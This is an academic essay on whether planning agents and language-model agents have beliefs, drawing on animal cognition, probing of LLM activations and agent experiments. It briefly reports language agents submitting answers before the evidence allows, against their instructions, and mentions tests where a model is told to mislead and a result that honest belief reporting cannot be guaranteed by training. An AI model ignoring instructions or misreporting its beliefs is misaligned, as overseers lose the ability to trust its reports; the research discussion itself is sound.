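Suppose that the door in the new house opens only if someone lifts it first, and that no door in training was like this. An exact Bayesian agent that gives this possibility a probability of 0 will never raise that probability, because 0 multiplied by anything is still 0. A neural network doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly and may generalise in ways its engineers didn't expect, but nothing in its training would have led it to try lifting. An agent with fixed weights can therefore revise what it learned in training to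 treat as variable, but probably can't revise the rest of its stored information.

Animals may have limits of this kind too. Starzak and Newen describe bees as having a built-in function for the sun's movement across the sky. Each bee has to learn the function's parameters for its location from experience, and it can apparently adjust these parameters but not the function itself. Starzak and Newen still think one can adequately describe the bee in terms of belief, although it uses information less flexibly than a rat or a jay.

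If a fixed framework doesn't prevent a bee from having belief-like states about nectar, fixed weights shouldn't prevent a robot from having them about milk. The case for calling the general information about doors stored in the weights a belief is weaker, because although this information affects many of the robot's predictions, no evidence that the robot meets can change it.

### Prediction without new images

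*Biased Dreams*, by Berger and colleagues, compares the predictions Dreamer-type models make with and without new evidence. They trained the models on four simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged body run, with five runs of 1 million steps each per task. They tested both continuous and categorical internal states, but left out the other changes that came with DreamerV2 and DreamerV3.

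To measure uncertainty, Berger and colleagues trained five additional networks to predict the model's next state. Disagreement among the five suggests that the model has had too little relevant experience. From each training run, they picked the 10 starting states with the least disagreement and the 10 with the most, and ran 50-step predictions 10 times from each state. In one condition, the model updated its state from a new image at every step and predicted one step ahead. In the other, it received no images after the start and based each prediction on the previous one. They also ran the same actions in a simulator to compare the predicted body positions with the true ones.

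With new images, predictions from familiar starting states stayed accurate, while those from unfamiliar states were poor at first and improved as images arrived, as one would expect of a system sensitive to evidence. Without images, errors grew in both cases, but disagreement among the five networks did not. It stayed low when the starting state was familiar, and it began high but quickly fell to the same low level when the state was unfamiliar. In the unfamiliar case, the measure therefore indicated increasing reliability while the predictions were getting worse.

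Berger and colleagues suggest that the models' predictions drift towards situations that were common in training. It is as though the robot started in an odd position on the cellar stairs and predicted that it would be in the kitchen as usual a few steps later. In plots of the models' states, predictions from unfamiliar starting points moved back towards familiar paths. A different type of model, which uses body positions instead of images, gave unstable predictions that remained highly uncertain. Berger and colleagues treat these plots as observations, not definitive findings.

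The drift also affected predicted rewards. In a larger set of predictions, from 1,000 random starting states per training run, the models consistently overestimated rewards when they had no new images but predicted them accurately when they did. This may be because a successful agent collects most of its experience while doing well, so predictions that drift towards familiar situations also drift towards success. That explanation is simpler than wishful thinking, which the pattern resembles.

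These results support the claim that the recurrent state responds to evidence when there is some, but they also suggest that such a model handles the absence of evidence badly. Mara becomes less sure about the milk if she hasn't looked in the fridge for a week, and a good informational state should similarly lose confidence. But the researchers used the five extra networks as a measuring tool, so the networks' agreement doesn't show that the agent itself was overconfident. The problem may also be milder in ordinary training, since DreamerV3's actor learns from imagined sequences of only 16 steps, not 50.

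### Changing the rules after training

Berger and colleagues used unusual starting states but left the physics of each task unchanged. Testing whether a planner can revise what it has learned about how things work requires changing the physics. An experimenter could hold the robot's weights fixed, make the fridge door open only when lifted, and record the robot's predictions over repeated attempts. If the predictions improved during one episode but returned to their original error at the start of the next, only the recurrent state would have changed. Repeating the test with training switched on would show how much experience the robot needs before the improvement lasts across episodes.

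The jays suggest a more demanding test. Suppose the robot has seen two cartons of milk from the same delivery, one in the fridge and one in the cellar. It opens the carton in the fridge and finds the milk has gone sour two days early. If it then goes to the shop without checking the cellar, it has probably used evidence about one carton to revise its information about the other. The experimenter would have to make sure the robot had not practised this response to sour milk in training. A robot that stops expecting good milk in the cellar only after opening the second carton also responds to evidence, but it infers less from it than the jays do.

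## Agents built on language models

Suppose the engineers rebuild Mara's robot around a language model. Mara tells it that she has moved the milk to the cellar, and it writes "The milk is in the cellar" in a file. People can read this sentence directly, unlike DreamerV3's codes or MuZero's hidden states. But storing a sentence isn't enough for belief, since a library stores sentences without believing them. If the robot's sentence is a belief, that is because of how the robot uses it.

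### From predicting text to acting

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists, called activations, pass through many layers, each of which updates every token's list using information from earlier tokens. The model then uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of a good model that, given "New Orleans is in", assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "aardvark". To generate text, a program picks a probable token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

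Training first adjusts the model's weights to make it better at predicting a vast collection of text, then to make it favour answers that people rate highly. After that, the weights usually stay fixed and each conversation starts from the same state, so anything the model learns about Mara's kitchen must come from the text it is reading.

Engineers turn the model into an agent by running it in a loop. A program supplies instructions, a description of the situation and a list of actions or tools. The model chooses an action and writes it out. The program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model chooses again. A memory file holds information the agent may need later.

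Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, call such systems language agents. Their main example is the characters that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for the simulated town of Smallville, using the language model GPT-3.5. Each character starts with a written backstory that includes its goals. The program records everything the character observes in ordinary sentences, which it adds to a "memory stream". Because the stream soon grows long, the language model scores memories for importance and picks out the relevant ones. It also draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan each day, which it can revise as things happen. One character's backstory gave it the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The character met and invited every resident of the town, asked what activities they would like, and worked their suggestions into its plans.

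A belief in such an agent could be in the activations, which exist only while the model processes a text, or in the agent's notes or written reasoning. It could also be the whole system's tendencies to act, speak and draw conclusions. The choice matters because these can conflict. For example, the robot's file might contain "cellar" while its activations encode "fridge" and it sets off for the shop.

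### Reading beliefs from activations

To get honest probabilities from people, economists can ask for the probability x of, say, rain, and pay 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.7 can expect 79 cents for announcing 0.7, but only 75 cents for announcing 0.9. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't collect the money and may not care about it. They also say that language models don't plan over long periods, though this is less true of agents like those in Smallville. However, researchers have complete access to a language model's activations, which they can read and alter.

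Researchers read a language model's activations with a probe, a separate program that receives some of the activations but not the text. If the probe can distinguish true sentences from false ones, the model may be marking sentences as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that such a marking must meet to some degree to be belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

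Accuracy requires the decoded answers to be mostly right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs, because true beliefs should help to explain why the model performs well. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone, using sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but none like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, roughly what guessing would achieve. Adding negations to the training data is easy. The deeper problem is that a test of accuracy needs sentences whose truth is settled, and most settled truths are also widely accepted and easy to verify online. A probe could detect either of those properties instead of truth and score just as well.

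Researchers can check whether a probe is coherent without knowing which sentences are true. If it gives "the milk is in the fridge" 0.9, it should give the negation 0.1 and "the milk and the eggs are in the fridge" no more than 0.9. Rephrasing a sentence shouldn't change the result. Burns and colleagues trained a probe mainly on coherence, and it too proved fragile when Herrmann and Levinstein tested it with negations. Coherence is too easy to satisfy, because a probe can be coherent while measuring something other than truth. In a consistent novel where the milk is in the cellar, for example, "true in the novel" obeys the same logical rules as "true".

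Uniformity means the model marks truth in the same way whatever the subject, so a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about numbers. Researchers could then find out what a model believes about questions whose answers nobody knows. But Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in the activations that separates truth from falsehood can differ even between statements about cities and their negations. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence against uniformity, and they accept that a model without a uniform marking might still track truth in different ways for different subjects. Uniformity would also not be enough for belief, since a model could mark popular opinions in the same way across every subject.

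The use criterion requires the model to rely on its marking of a statement as true or false when it works out what to write, as one relies on a belief. Marks and Tegmark tested this by asking a model whether a statement was true, then altering the activations that seemed to mark it as true and checking whether the answer got worse. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a researcher pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain, that is evidence of use. But an effect on the output isn't enough to show belief. Editing a model's internal state so that it treats "People" as singular should make it continue with "is" instead of "are", but the edited state concerns only grammar. It is also harder to say how the output should change when a belief is edited, because that depends on what the model is trying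 to do.

### What the four conditions leave out

The table matches these conditions to the minimal account. The comparison is an inference, because Herrmann and Levinstein wrote about language models and drew on decision theory, not on work on animals.

| Condition | Nearest part of the minimal account | What the condition does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Informational states carry information about how things are | Whether the information can guide more than one response |
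| Coherence | Combinability, and keeping stored information consistent | Whether the system restores consistency after new evidence |
| Uniformity | None | Whether states in different formats can work together |
| Use | Decoupling from response, and combinability | Whether the same state guides action under different goals |

An animal could have beliefs without meeting the uniformity condition. A jay might store places in one format and times in another, and still combine them when it decides where to search. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that the condition is meant to help researchers who use probes. Their whole proposal also concerns how a system marks sentences as true, and jays don't have sentences.

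Two things are missing, and one is belief revision. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time, partly because researchers had not yet developed good methods for comparing probes at different times. They note that a model can change during training and, temporarily, within a conversation as it reads something new. The minimal account must cover revision because epistemic dispositions are among its criteria. An experimenter could tell a model that Mara has emptied the fridge and see whether the marking changes for "there is milk in the fridge" and "Mara can make porridge without going to the shop", but not for "Mara owns a fridge".

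The other is decoupling from motivation. Herrmann and Levinstein come close to it when they say that true beliefs would help a model that aims to deceive as much as one that aims to inform. Researchers could test for it by instructing the model to tell Mara where the milk is and, in a separate run, to mislead her about it. A belief about the milk should stay the same while the model's words change. If the representation that supposedly marks truth reversed along with the instruction, it would be tracking what the model was about to assert.

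### Good representations and doubtful goals

Levinstein has since taken up the wider question with Simon Goldstein in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, where they draw five conditions from the main philosophical theories of representation. Internal states should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, figure in familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions.

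Their main case study is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". The training data didn't include the rules or a description of the board. There are far too many possible games to memorise, yet the model usually predicted legal moves. Probes could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

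Even if all this is true, Othello-GPT may not believe anything about the board. The minimal account requires motivational states as well as informational ones. Othello-GPT has learned which moves can come next, but nothing in its training rewarded winning. It has much of what the account requires in informational states but shows no clear sign of motivational ones.

Goldstein and Levinstein reach a similar verdict about language models in general. Nearly every theory of belief requires dispositions to act, and for a chatbot the issue is whether its outputs are stable enough that goals best explain them. Its behaviour in games resembles carrying out a plan, which they find suggestive but not decisive. The case for representation is therefore much stronger than the case for belief.

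List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, is more willing to speak of belief. He defines belief and desire much as the minimal account defines informational and motivational states. He considers the objection that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users or prompts, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs. Drawing on an earlier argument by Levinstein and Herrmann, he replies that training only reduces prediction errors, but representing the world accurately may be a good way to reduce them. Training could therefore produce, as a by-product, internal states that play the role of beliefs.

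Like the earlier comparison between reward training and evolution, this argument rebuts the claim that such training rules out belief, but it doesn't establish that any model has beliefs. List agrees that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. The inconsistent answers also still need explaining. Each prompt may produce a different state, or the model may have a stable state that its answers don't always express, and only the second possibility would support attributing beliefs to it.

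One test comes from List's account of control, in which a state is the "difference-making cause" of an action if the agent wouldn't have acted without it, and would have acted with it in other similar circumstances. Suppose the robot goes to the cellar. Its representation of the milk as being there is the difference-making cause if the robot wouldn't have gone without it, and would still have gone if Mara had worded her request differently. An agent that answers inconsistently may fail the second condition. The robot's goals must be the same across these circumstances, since a belief about milk shouldn't send it to the cellar when Mara wants a newspaper.

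Asking the model about its beliefs doesn't solve this problem. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to produce an agent that reports its beliefs honestly, even if all the feedback is correct.

### Beliefs written in a file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents have a better claim to belief than bare language models, because an agent's files list beliefs and desires separately and its program specifies how the model uses them. Their best candidate for an agent's belief that P is a sentence in its memory stream that means P, and their best candidate for a desire that P is the sentence "You desire that P".

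Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that almost all the theories they consider allow language agents to have beliefs and desires. Robert Stalnaker's dispositionalism defines the two together. To believe that P is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. The character planning the party behaved like this, since its invitations would tend to bring about a successful party if its memories of the town were correct. Interpretationists ask whether beliefs and desires make sense of the behaviour, and it is hard to see what connects the character's many conversations without the goal of a party.

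The exceptions involve consciousness. If desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to come about, an agent that feels nothing has no desires. Eric Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience among the dispositions that make up belief, so on his view an agent without it could be at most a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we could plausibly recognise beliefs in visiting aliens while still unsure whether the aliens were conscious.

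Another worry is that the argument would also attribute beliefs to very simple systems. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that on Stalnaker's theory even a simple reinforcement-learning agent could have beliefs, provided it responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goal. The foraging robot with its single number for the orchard might then have beliefs, though the minimal account is meant partly to exclude it. If several theories are permissive for the same reason, their agreement gives the argument only weak support.

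Smallville's characters meet the minimal account's standards better than the foraging robot does. An engineer could replace the sentence about the party with the goal of avoiding the neighbours, without changing the character's memories of where they live. Those memories would then help the character avoid them. This answers the question about reuse, one of the four about separation. The memories aren't wholly independent of goals, because the characters consider their goals when deciding which observations to attend to, but people's goals also affect what they notice.

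The weak point is retrieval, because a sentence in the memory stream affects nothing until the program passes it to the language model. If the robot's file contains the sentence "The milk is in the cellar", but the program never selects it when Mara asks for porridge, the robot has no tendency to go to the cellar for the milk. Occasional lapses needn't rule out belief, since people also fail to recall things they know. But if the robot does believe that the milk is in the cellar, the belief consists of the sentence together with a process that reliably finds it when it matters and a model that acts on it, not the sentence alone.

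Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argue that language agents have wellbeing, meaning that things can go well or badly for them in a way that matters morally. They say that all major theories of wellbeing make it depend partly on a being's mental life. On one of these theories, a being is better off when more of its desires are satisfied, so a successful party would be good for the character who wanted it. They deny that wellbeing requires consciousness. They conclude that the uncertainty is great enough that people should dramatically change how they treat AI systems, though they don't claim to have proved that any such system has wellbeing.

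Much of this depends on desire. Suppose a programmer adds "You desire that the sofa stay where it is" to a character's file, in a town where nobody can move furniture. If the sentence were enough for a desire, typing it would improve the character's life, because the desire would always be satisfied. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that the sentence must guide what the character does, and this one doesn't. But then every supposed desire has to pass the test of stable action, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider it unresolved whether language models pass that test. Good evidence about an agent's beliefs would not settle whether its supposed desires pass.

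### Answering before the evidence is in

An object is under one of four cups. An agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it. The agent writes "Possible: cups 2, 4" and then submits cup 4 as its final answer.

Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, found that language agents often do this. They tested three fairly small models that read both text and images: Qwen3.5-4B and two versions of Qwen3-VL. Before each action, the model had to write out the answers it still considered possible. They instructed it to answer only once the evidence identified the answer.

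The tests came from three collections. HiddenGames contains seven tasks, including Minesweeper and puzzles with cups and lamps. In Pro-Worlds, the agent moves a small window over a large picture, up to 35 times, and then usually chooses among eight candidates. RoboQuest takes place in simulated kitchens, where the agent might have to weigh parcels to find the odd one. The researchers trained the models only on HiddenGames and tested them on new games from that collection and on the other two.

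Training that rewards a correct final answer also rewards lucky guesses. But the simulator for HiddenGames has the rules and every observation, so it can compute the exact belief state, in the technical sense, at each step. Sin and colleagues used these belief states to build a "teacher" that compares answering now with looking further. After cups 1 and 3 have been lifted, lifting either remaining cup scores about 0 and submitting either scores −7.42, whether or not the object is under that cup.

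At each point in a game the training method samples several possible turns from the model and weights each one in proportion to

score of the turn − average score of the other turns

If three turns lift a cup and one guesses, each lift gets a weight of 0 − (−7.42 ÷ 3), or about 2.5, and the guess gets −7.42. Training makes the positively weighted lifts more likely and the guess less likely. The score depends only on the action, but training also adjusts the written line because it is part of the turn.

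Before training, when the evidence was insufficient and the belief line still named several answers, the models gave an answer on 3 to 68 per cent of turns, depending on the model and the collection. After training, they did so on 0.1 to 2.2 per cent, and their accuracy was on average 17.1 percentage points higher than that of the original models without a belief line.

This could have happened because the models learned to read the evidence better. The next table shows how often the line named exactly the answers still possible, before and after training, as a percentage of all turns. (RoboQuest has no exact belief state, so there language models judged the lines.)

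| Collection | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | 47.8 → 60.3 | 46.8 → 41.0 | 48.4 → 45.5 |
| Pro-Worlds | 82.4 → 75.0 | 77.1 → 69.3 | 75.7 → 70.8 |
| RoboQuest | 83.8 → 84.2 | 72.0 → 77.9 | 73.7 → 85.9 |

The lines didn't improve consistently, and the largest gain, on HiddenGames, came from Qwen3.5-4B writing fewer unreadable ones. Training mostly strengthened the link between line and action. Sin and colleagues estimate that acting on the line accounts for 53 to 83 per cent of the fall in early answers on the tasks with cups, lamps and similar objects, nearly all of it on Pro-Worlds, and about four-fifths on RoboQuest. They attribute the rest to lines that settled on a single answer less quickly. Rewarding the line alone didn't help. Qwen3-VL-4B trained that way scored 24.6 per cent on HiddenGames, compared with 24.5 per cent without training, and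 got worse on the other two collections.

So the untrained agents' fault lay mainly in how they acted. It is less clear that they acted against their beliefs, because an agent that thinks the object is under cup 2 or cup 4 doesn't contradict itself by guessing cup 4. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the agent and each further lift reduces that value by k. Guessing is worth 0.5, and lifting one more cup shows where the object is and is worth 1 − k, so guessing is the sensible choice if k is more than 0.5. The untrained models may have had much the same information as the trained ones but given less weight to getting the answer right. Their instructions were to wait, but neither an instruction nor a training reward guarantees that a model has the matching goal.

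On that reading, training changed what the agents sought but left their information roughly as it was, as expected if information is decoupled from motivation. The reading also fits the finding that when agents named a single possibility and then answered, they gave that answer at least 96 per cent of the time, both before and after training. The written lines look more like beliefs because they accompanied hasty guesses under one set of tendencies and patient searches under another. But these patterns in what the models wrote and did don't show that the written lines caused the actions, since the same activations could have produced both.

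The results for revision are weaker. After naming a single cup, the trained Qwen3-VL-4B sometimes took one more step before answering, and in 46 of 48 such cases it lifted the cup it had named, which looks like a sensible check. But when a line was wrong, the line after the check repeated the same wrong answer 66 per cent of the time. Agents that act on what they write will also act on their mistakes, and Sin and colleagues identify misreading the evidence as the next obstacle.

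### A separate record to consult

Kaelbling and colleagues' robot had one component to estimate its position and another to choose its actions. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies this division to language agents. A separate module tracks what is known and what is uncertain, and the language model can query it in plain language before acting.

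In ALFWorld, one of the three text-based games, an agent may have to find an egg, heat it and put it somewhere. The module first gives equal probability to every place where the game could have put the egg. With five such places, each gets 0.2, and if the agent finds no egg in the fridge, the other four rise to 0.25. When the model sends the query "where is egg", the module lists the remaining places, most probable first.

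Kumar and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without retraining any of them. They combined the module with a simple simulator, which in most of the tests only warns the agent that an action won't work. The combination improved results in every case, but only slightly where the model could already complete nearly every task, as Sonnet could in ALFWorld.

To test whether memory alone could produce these gains, Kumar and colleagues built a version that remembered what the agent had seen but kept no probabilities for things it hadn't. The full record did consistently better. They take this to show the value of representing uncertainty, but the full record also contained more information about the game. They had built the module from the game's own rules, so it ruled out places that could never contain an egg, while the memory-only version recorded only that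 the agent hadn't yet seen one. In one game the egg was in the garbage can. Sonnet without the record used up all its actions on other places, including some where the game never puts eggs. With the record, it tried the likelier places on the list and then looked in the can. Some of the benefit therefore came from the extra information, which an agent could have received as a plain list.

Another of their experiments better isolates the effect of the probabilities. The researchers changed ALFWorld so that some places were much more likely than others, and compared a record that gave the probabilities with one that listed the same places in random order. Agents had similar success in the end with either record, but took fewer steps when they had the probabilities, so they were using how likely each place was as well as which places were possible. This saving is expected, because with four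 possible places the researchers' formula gives probabilities of about 0.54, 0.23, 0.14 and 0.10. An agent that searches in that order needs 1.8 searches on average, compared with 2.5 for one that searches at random.

### Whose belief is the record?

The module in these experiments meets several of the criteria by itself. Its information about the egg can be used for any task involving the egg, and it changes immediately in response to evidence. But the module has no motivation, so if anything here has beliefs, it must be the module and the language model together.

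Whether the model and its record form one believer depends on how the model uses the record, which it may ignore. Kumar and colleagues mention work by Qian and colleagues in which agents had a perfect simulator of their surroundings but often failed to consult it when it would have helped, or misused its output. Similarly, if Mara owns an excellent street atlas but never opens it, she may have no idea where the station is.

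Sin and colleagues' agents received their own last belief line at every turn without having to request it. But they also received the full history of their actions and observations, and could in principle have based every decision on that history alone. Sin and colleagues describe another system, Agent-BRACE, by Singh and colleagues, whose policy receives the stated belief instead of the history. Information about earlier events can therefore affect its actions only through that belief.

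That arrangement guarantees that the record affects the agent's actions, but not that the evidence supports the record. During training, a language model grades Agent-BRACE's claims by comparing them with the hidden truth. If two cups are equally likely to be the right one, it rewards a claim that names only the right cup, even though that claim is a lucky guess. This training could weaken the link between record and evidence even as the design strengthens the link between record and action. The minimal account requires both links.

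The engineers could test this in Mara's robot by changing "cellar" to "fridge" in its file's sentence about the milk, much as they could alter its record of the jamming door. If the robot then tells Mara that the milk is in the fridge but still walks to the cellar, the sentence guides only what it says. If it walks to the fridge and warns a visitor not to unplug the fridge, the sentence affects its behavior in many of the ways a belief would. The engineers should then take the milk out while the robot watches. If the robot keeps reading "fridge" from its file and looking there, the record guides its actions, but the robot cannot correct it.

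## Whether the criteria are anthropocentric

A critic may suspect that the real test for belief is resemblance to humans, since it is tempting to attribute beliefs more readily to an agent that writes readable notes than to a rat or MuZero.

People who call criteria for belief anthropocentric may be making any of these complaints:

- The criteria come from human cases.
- They demand abilities that only humans have.
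- They assume that every mind divides into beliefs and desires, because people describe one another that way.

Philosophers did learn what belief is from people, as the complaint about origins says, but it doesn't follow that only people can meet the criteria. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, David Hume started from the human case and argued by analogy that animals think and reason too. Shevlin (2026) offers a useful comparison with vision in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*. Light causes opposite electrical changes in the light-sensitive cells of vertebrate and insect eyes. People knew about seeing from their own case long before they learned this, and they still count insects as seeing.

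Criteria for belief that are drawn from the human case become anthropocentric when they include a feature only because people have it. Sensitivity to evidence has a better justification, because a jay's information about a changing world goes out of date just as a person's does. Other proposed features are harder to defend. Shevlin mentions an account by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum on which evidence against a belief typically puts the believer in an unpleasant state. A creature that corrected its mistakes calmly would not meet that criterion, even though it might keep better track of the facts than we do.

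### A web of beliefs and a dog's bone

Donald Davidson argued that animals have no beliefs. In a passage that Stich (1979) quotes in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, Davidson asks how sure we are that some ancient people believed the earth was flat. Our earth is a large, cool body that circles a hot star, and he questions whether people who believed nothing of the kind were thinking about *this* earth. His argument requires only that this doubt make sense. If it does, a belief gets its subject from its place among other beliefs, and most of those must be true, because "too much mistake simply blurs the focus".

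For a dog barking up a tree to believe that a squirrel is in the tree, it would need beliefs about what squirrels and trees are, and those beliefs would depend on further ones. As Starzak and Newen reconstruct the argument, Davidson holds that a single belief requires an endless number of true ones, and that animals therefore have no beliefs, because no animal has that many.

Stich's version concerns what we can say about animals. Fido, a dog, watches his master bury a meaty bone and then digs at the spot. It seems obvious that he believes a bone is there, yet he knows nothing about what bones do in a body, would ignore a blue whale's collarbone, and would chew a well-flavoured plastic bone. We wouldn't say that a person so ignorant of bones had the concept of a bone.

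David Armstrong suggested that animal psychologists might eventually discover exactly what dogs believe. Stich replies that they could list every shape, texture and chemical that makes Fido treat something as a bone and still be unable to state his belief in English. "Fido believes there is a bone here" would be wrong, and "Fido believes there is an object here with this geometry and these organic molecules" would be worse, since Fido knows no chemistry. Engineers might likewise work out exactly which screens lead to a certain hidden state in MuZero and still have no English sentence for that state's content.

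Stich's conclusion in 1979 was milder than the view Starzak and Newen attribute to him, that we could never be justified in ascribing beliefs to animals. He distinguished the structure of belief, meaning how beliefs interact with desires, perception and one another, from content that we can put into words. He argued that animals, and also automata, may have states with the right structure but no content we can specify. He thought our ordinary concept of belief can't settle whether these states are beliefs.

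Stich also traced the anthropocentrism to the requirement that every belief have specifiable content. We can say what others believe only if their beliefs form a network much like ours, so this requirement would sort creatures by their similarity to us. He expected a scientific psychology to drop it early. He is therefore less opposed to the minimal account than he first appears, but he also noticed that if nobody can say what a state's content is, it is unclear when the state is true. This is a problem for the minimal account, which requires believers to adjust their information to evidence, because such adjustment makes little sense unless the information can be right or wrong.

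### Approximate descriptions

Starzak and Newen argue that belief reports can explain behaviour without matching the believer's own way of thinking. They use the example of a boy called Davy, who comes home crying from his first day at school. His mother tells his father that Davy thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict. Davy may not know that the teacher is Mexican, but his father now understands why he is crying. No two people have the same web of beliefs, and people who lived 2,000 years ago lacked many of ours, but we still explain what they did by what they believed. It would therefore be unfair to demand an exact match from dogs.

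Starzak and Newen also think the sceptics' picture of human belief is too intellectual. The beliefs that guide people's actions are often coarse and unspoken, and putting them into words distorts them. When Mara finds the light switch in the dark, the sentence "the switch is 10 centimetres left of the door frame" is more exact than the belief that guides her hand. If words describe Mara's belief only roughly, then it is no special problem for attributing a belief to Fido that they describe his only roughly too.

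These replies work better against Stich than against Davidson. Davy has a definite thought about his teacher, which his mother describes roughly, whereas Davidson doubts that the dog has any thought to describe. To answer Davidson, Starzak and Newen also need their point that webs of belief vary in richness, with no sharp line where a web becomes rich enough. A toddler's web is thin too, so if Davidson insisted on a line, he would have to explain why it falls between the toddler and the dog.

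We can describe the content of a state, and what would make it true, without finding a sentence that matches it. *Thoughts Animals Can Think* (2001) recommends theories on which content isn't linguistic, such as Stalnaker's, which uses possible worlds, or ways things could be. On such a theory, Fido's state divides the possibilities into those where digging here uncovers the thing he wants to chew and those where it doesn't. His state is true if the actual situation is in the first group, whether or not English has a word for that thing. The same method would work for MuZero if its hidden state tracks something in the game besides the score.

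Starzak and Newen also think approximate descriptions of animals succeed because we share basic abilities with many species, such as recognising objects and expecting them to persist when out of sight. This argument applies less easily to machines. A planner trained on one video game doesn't inherit these abilities, and may divide the screen in ways that correspond to nothing we would pick out. Language models share something different with us because they learned from human writing. That makes sentences a natural way to describe the information they store, but it doesn't show that they use that information as we do.

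### Davidson's language requirement

Davidson had another argument, which turns on his claim that a believer must have the concept of belief. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, sets it out as follows:

1. Anything with propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. Anything with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Anything with the concept of belief has language.

The argument's conclusion is that anything with propositional attitudes has language. The argument is valid, but Roskies argues that no single meaning of "the concept of belief" makes all its premises true.

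On a demanding reading, having the concept means understanding that other people can hold false beliefs. Children say things like "I think the ball is under the bed" long before they pass the usual tests of this understanding, so premise 2 is false. If infants already have this understanding, as some experiments suggest, premise 3 is false instead.

On an undemanding reading, having the concept of belief only requires grasping that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Davidson seems to have meant something like this, because he treated surprise as the mark of having the concept. But surprise doesn't require language. In Karen Wynn's experiments, five-month-old infants watched two toys go behind a screen, one after the other. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer at outcomes that violate their expectations.

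Roskies considers an intermediate reading, on which the concept involves ascribing mental states to others. Low-ranking primates approach food near a dominant male only when he can't see it, which suggests that they track what he sees. It is less clear whether any animal ascribes *beliefs* to others, and Roskies allows that this might require language. But she finds no argument in Davidson that a believer must be able to ascribe beliefs to others.

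Davidson did explain why communication matters. Murphy's lecture summary *Donald Davidson* illustrates his explanation with two monkeys that normally scream at lions. In poor light, one of them reacts to a lion as though it were a gazelle. The other has now seen a mistaken response, and Davidson thought that only such exchanges could give a creature the idea of a mistake. Roskies objects that the monkeys could do all this without speech. She adds that a monkey would already have to regard its companion as part of an outside world, though the exchange was supposed to provide the idea of such a world.

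Roskies's case is strong against Davidson, who chose surprise as the test himself, but weaker against someone who requires more than surprise. In training, DreamerV3 calculates the difference between its predictions and the camera images, and few people would say that it grasps the difference between appearance and reality by doing so. Longer looking might come from an equally simple comparison. *Animal Belief* (2000), which also finds Davidson's argument inadequate, holds that a believer must be able to tell a change in its beliefs from a change in the world, and that this requires counterfactual thought and therefore language. The step from counterfactual thought to language is doubtful if a creature can represent how things would have been without putting it into words. Roskies says that her criticisms only remove an obstacle and don't establish that animals have beliefs.

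Requiring language for belief would exclude jays and every planning agent that lacks language, but it would leave open whether agents built on language models have beliefs. Davidson held that a speaker must express thoughts as well as produce sentences, and whether these agents have thoughts to express is the question at issue. In *Rational Animals*, he declined to say whether computers' origin was the only thing that kept them from being rational.

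### Whether fact and value must come apart

The minimal account doesn't require language or the concept of belief, so the complaint about human abilities mostly doesn't apply to it. The complaint about dividing minds into beliefs and desires is more serious. Starzak and Newen call this division a core commitment of folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires. Perhaps requiring beliefs to be decoupled from motivation just turns that practice into a criterion.

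Sterelny and others give reasons for separating fact from value that don't depend on how people talk. An animal that stores facts separately from values can reuse those facts when its needs change. But a critic can accept this and still imagine an agent that mixes fact and value in every state, copes just as well, and fails the test for belief because its mind is built differently.

Suppose the foraging robot stores one number for the orchard, the chance of finding apples multiplied by what apples are worth to it. With a chance of 0.9 and a worth of 0.5, the number is 0.45. The robot also records the current worth of apples, and rescales its number whenever that changes. If apples fall in worth from 0.5 to 0.1, the new number is

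0.45 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.09

This is what a planner would get by multiplying 0.9 by 0.1. The robot doesn't store 0.9 anywhere, but it behaves as though it knew the chance.

Then the robot fills its store, and apples become worth nothing. Its number for the orchard drops to 0, and so does its number for a bare field where the chance of apples was only 0.2. When apples regain their value, the robot can't recover the difference by rescaling, because it would have to divide 0 by 0. So each time its store fills, it loses the information about where the apples are. The engineers could fix this by making it keep the old numbers until apples matter again, but then it would be preserving a fact through a change in motivation.

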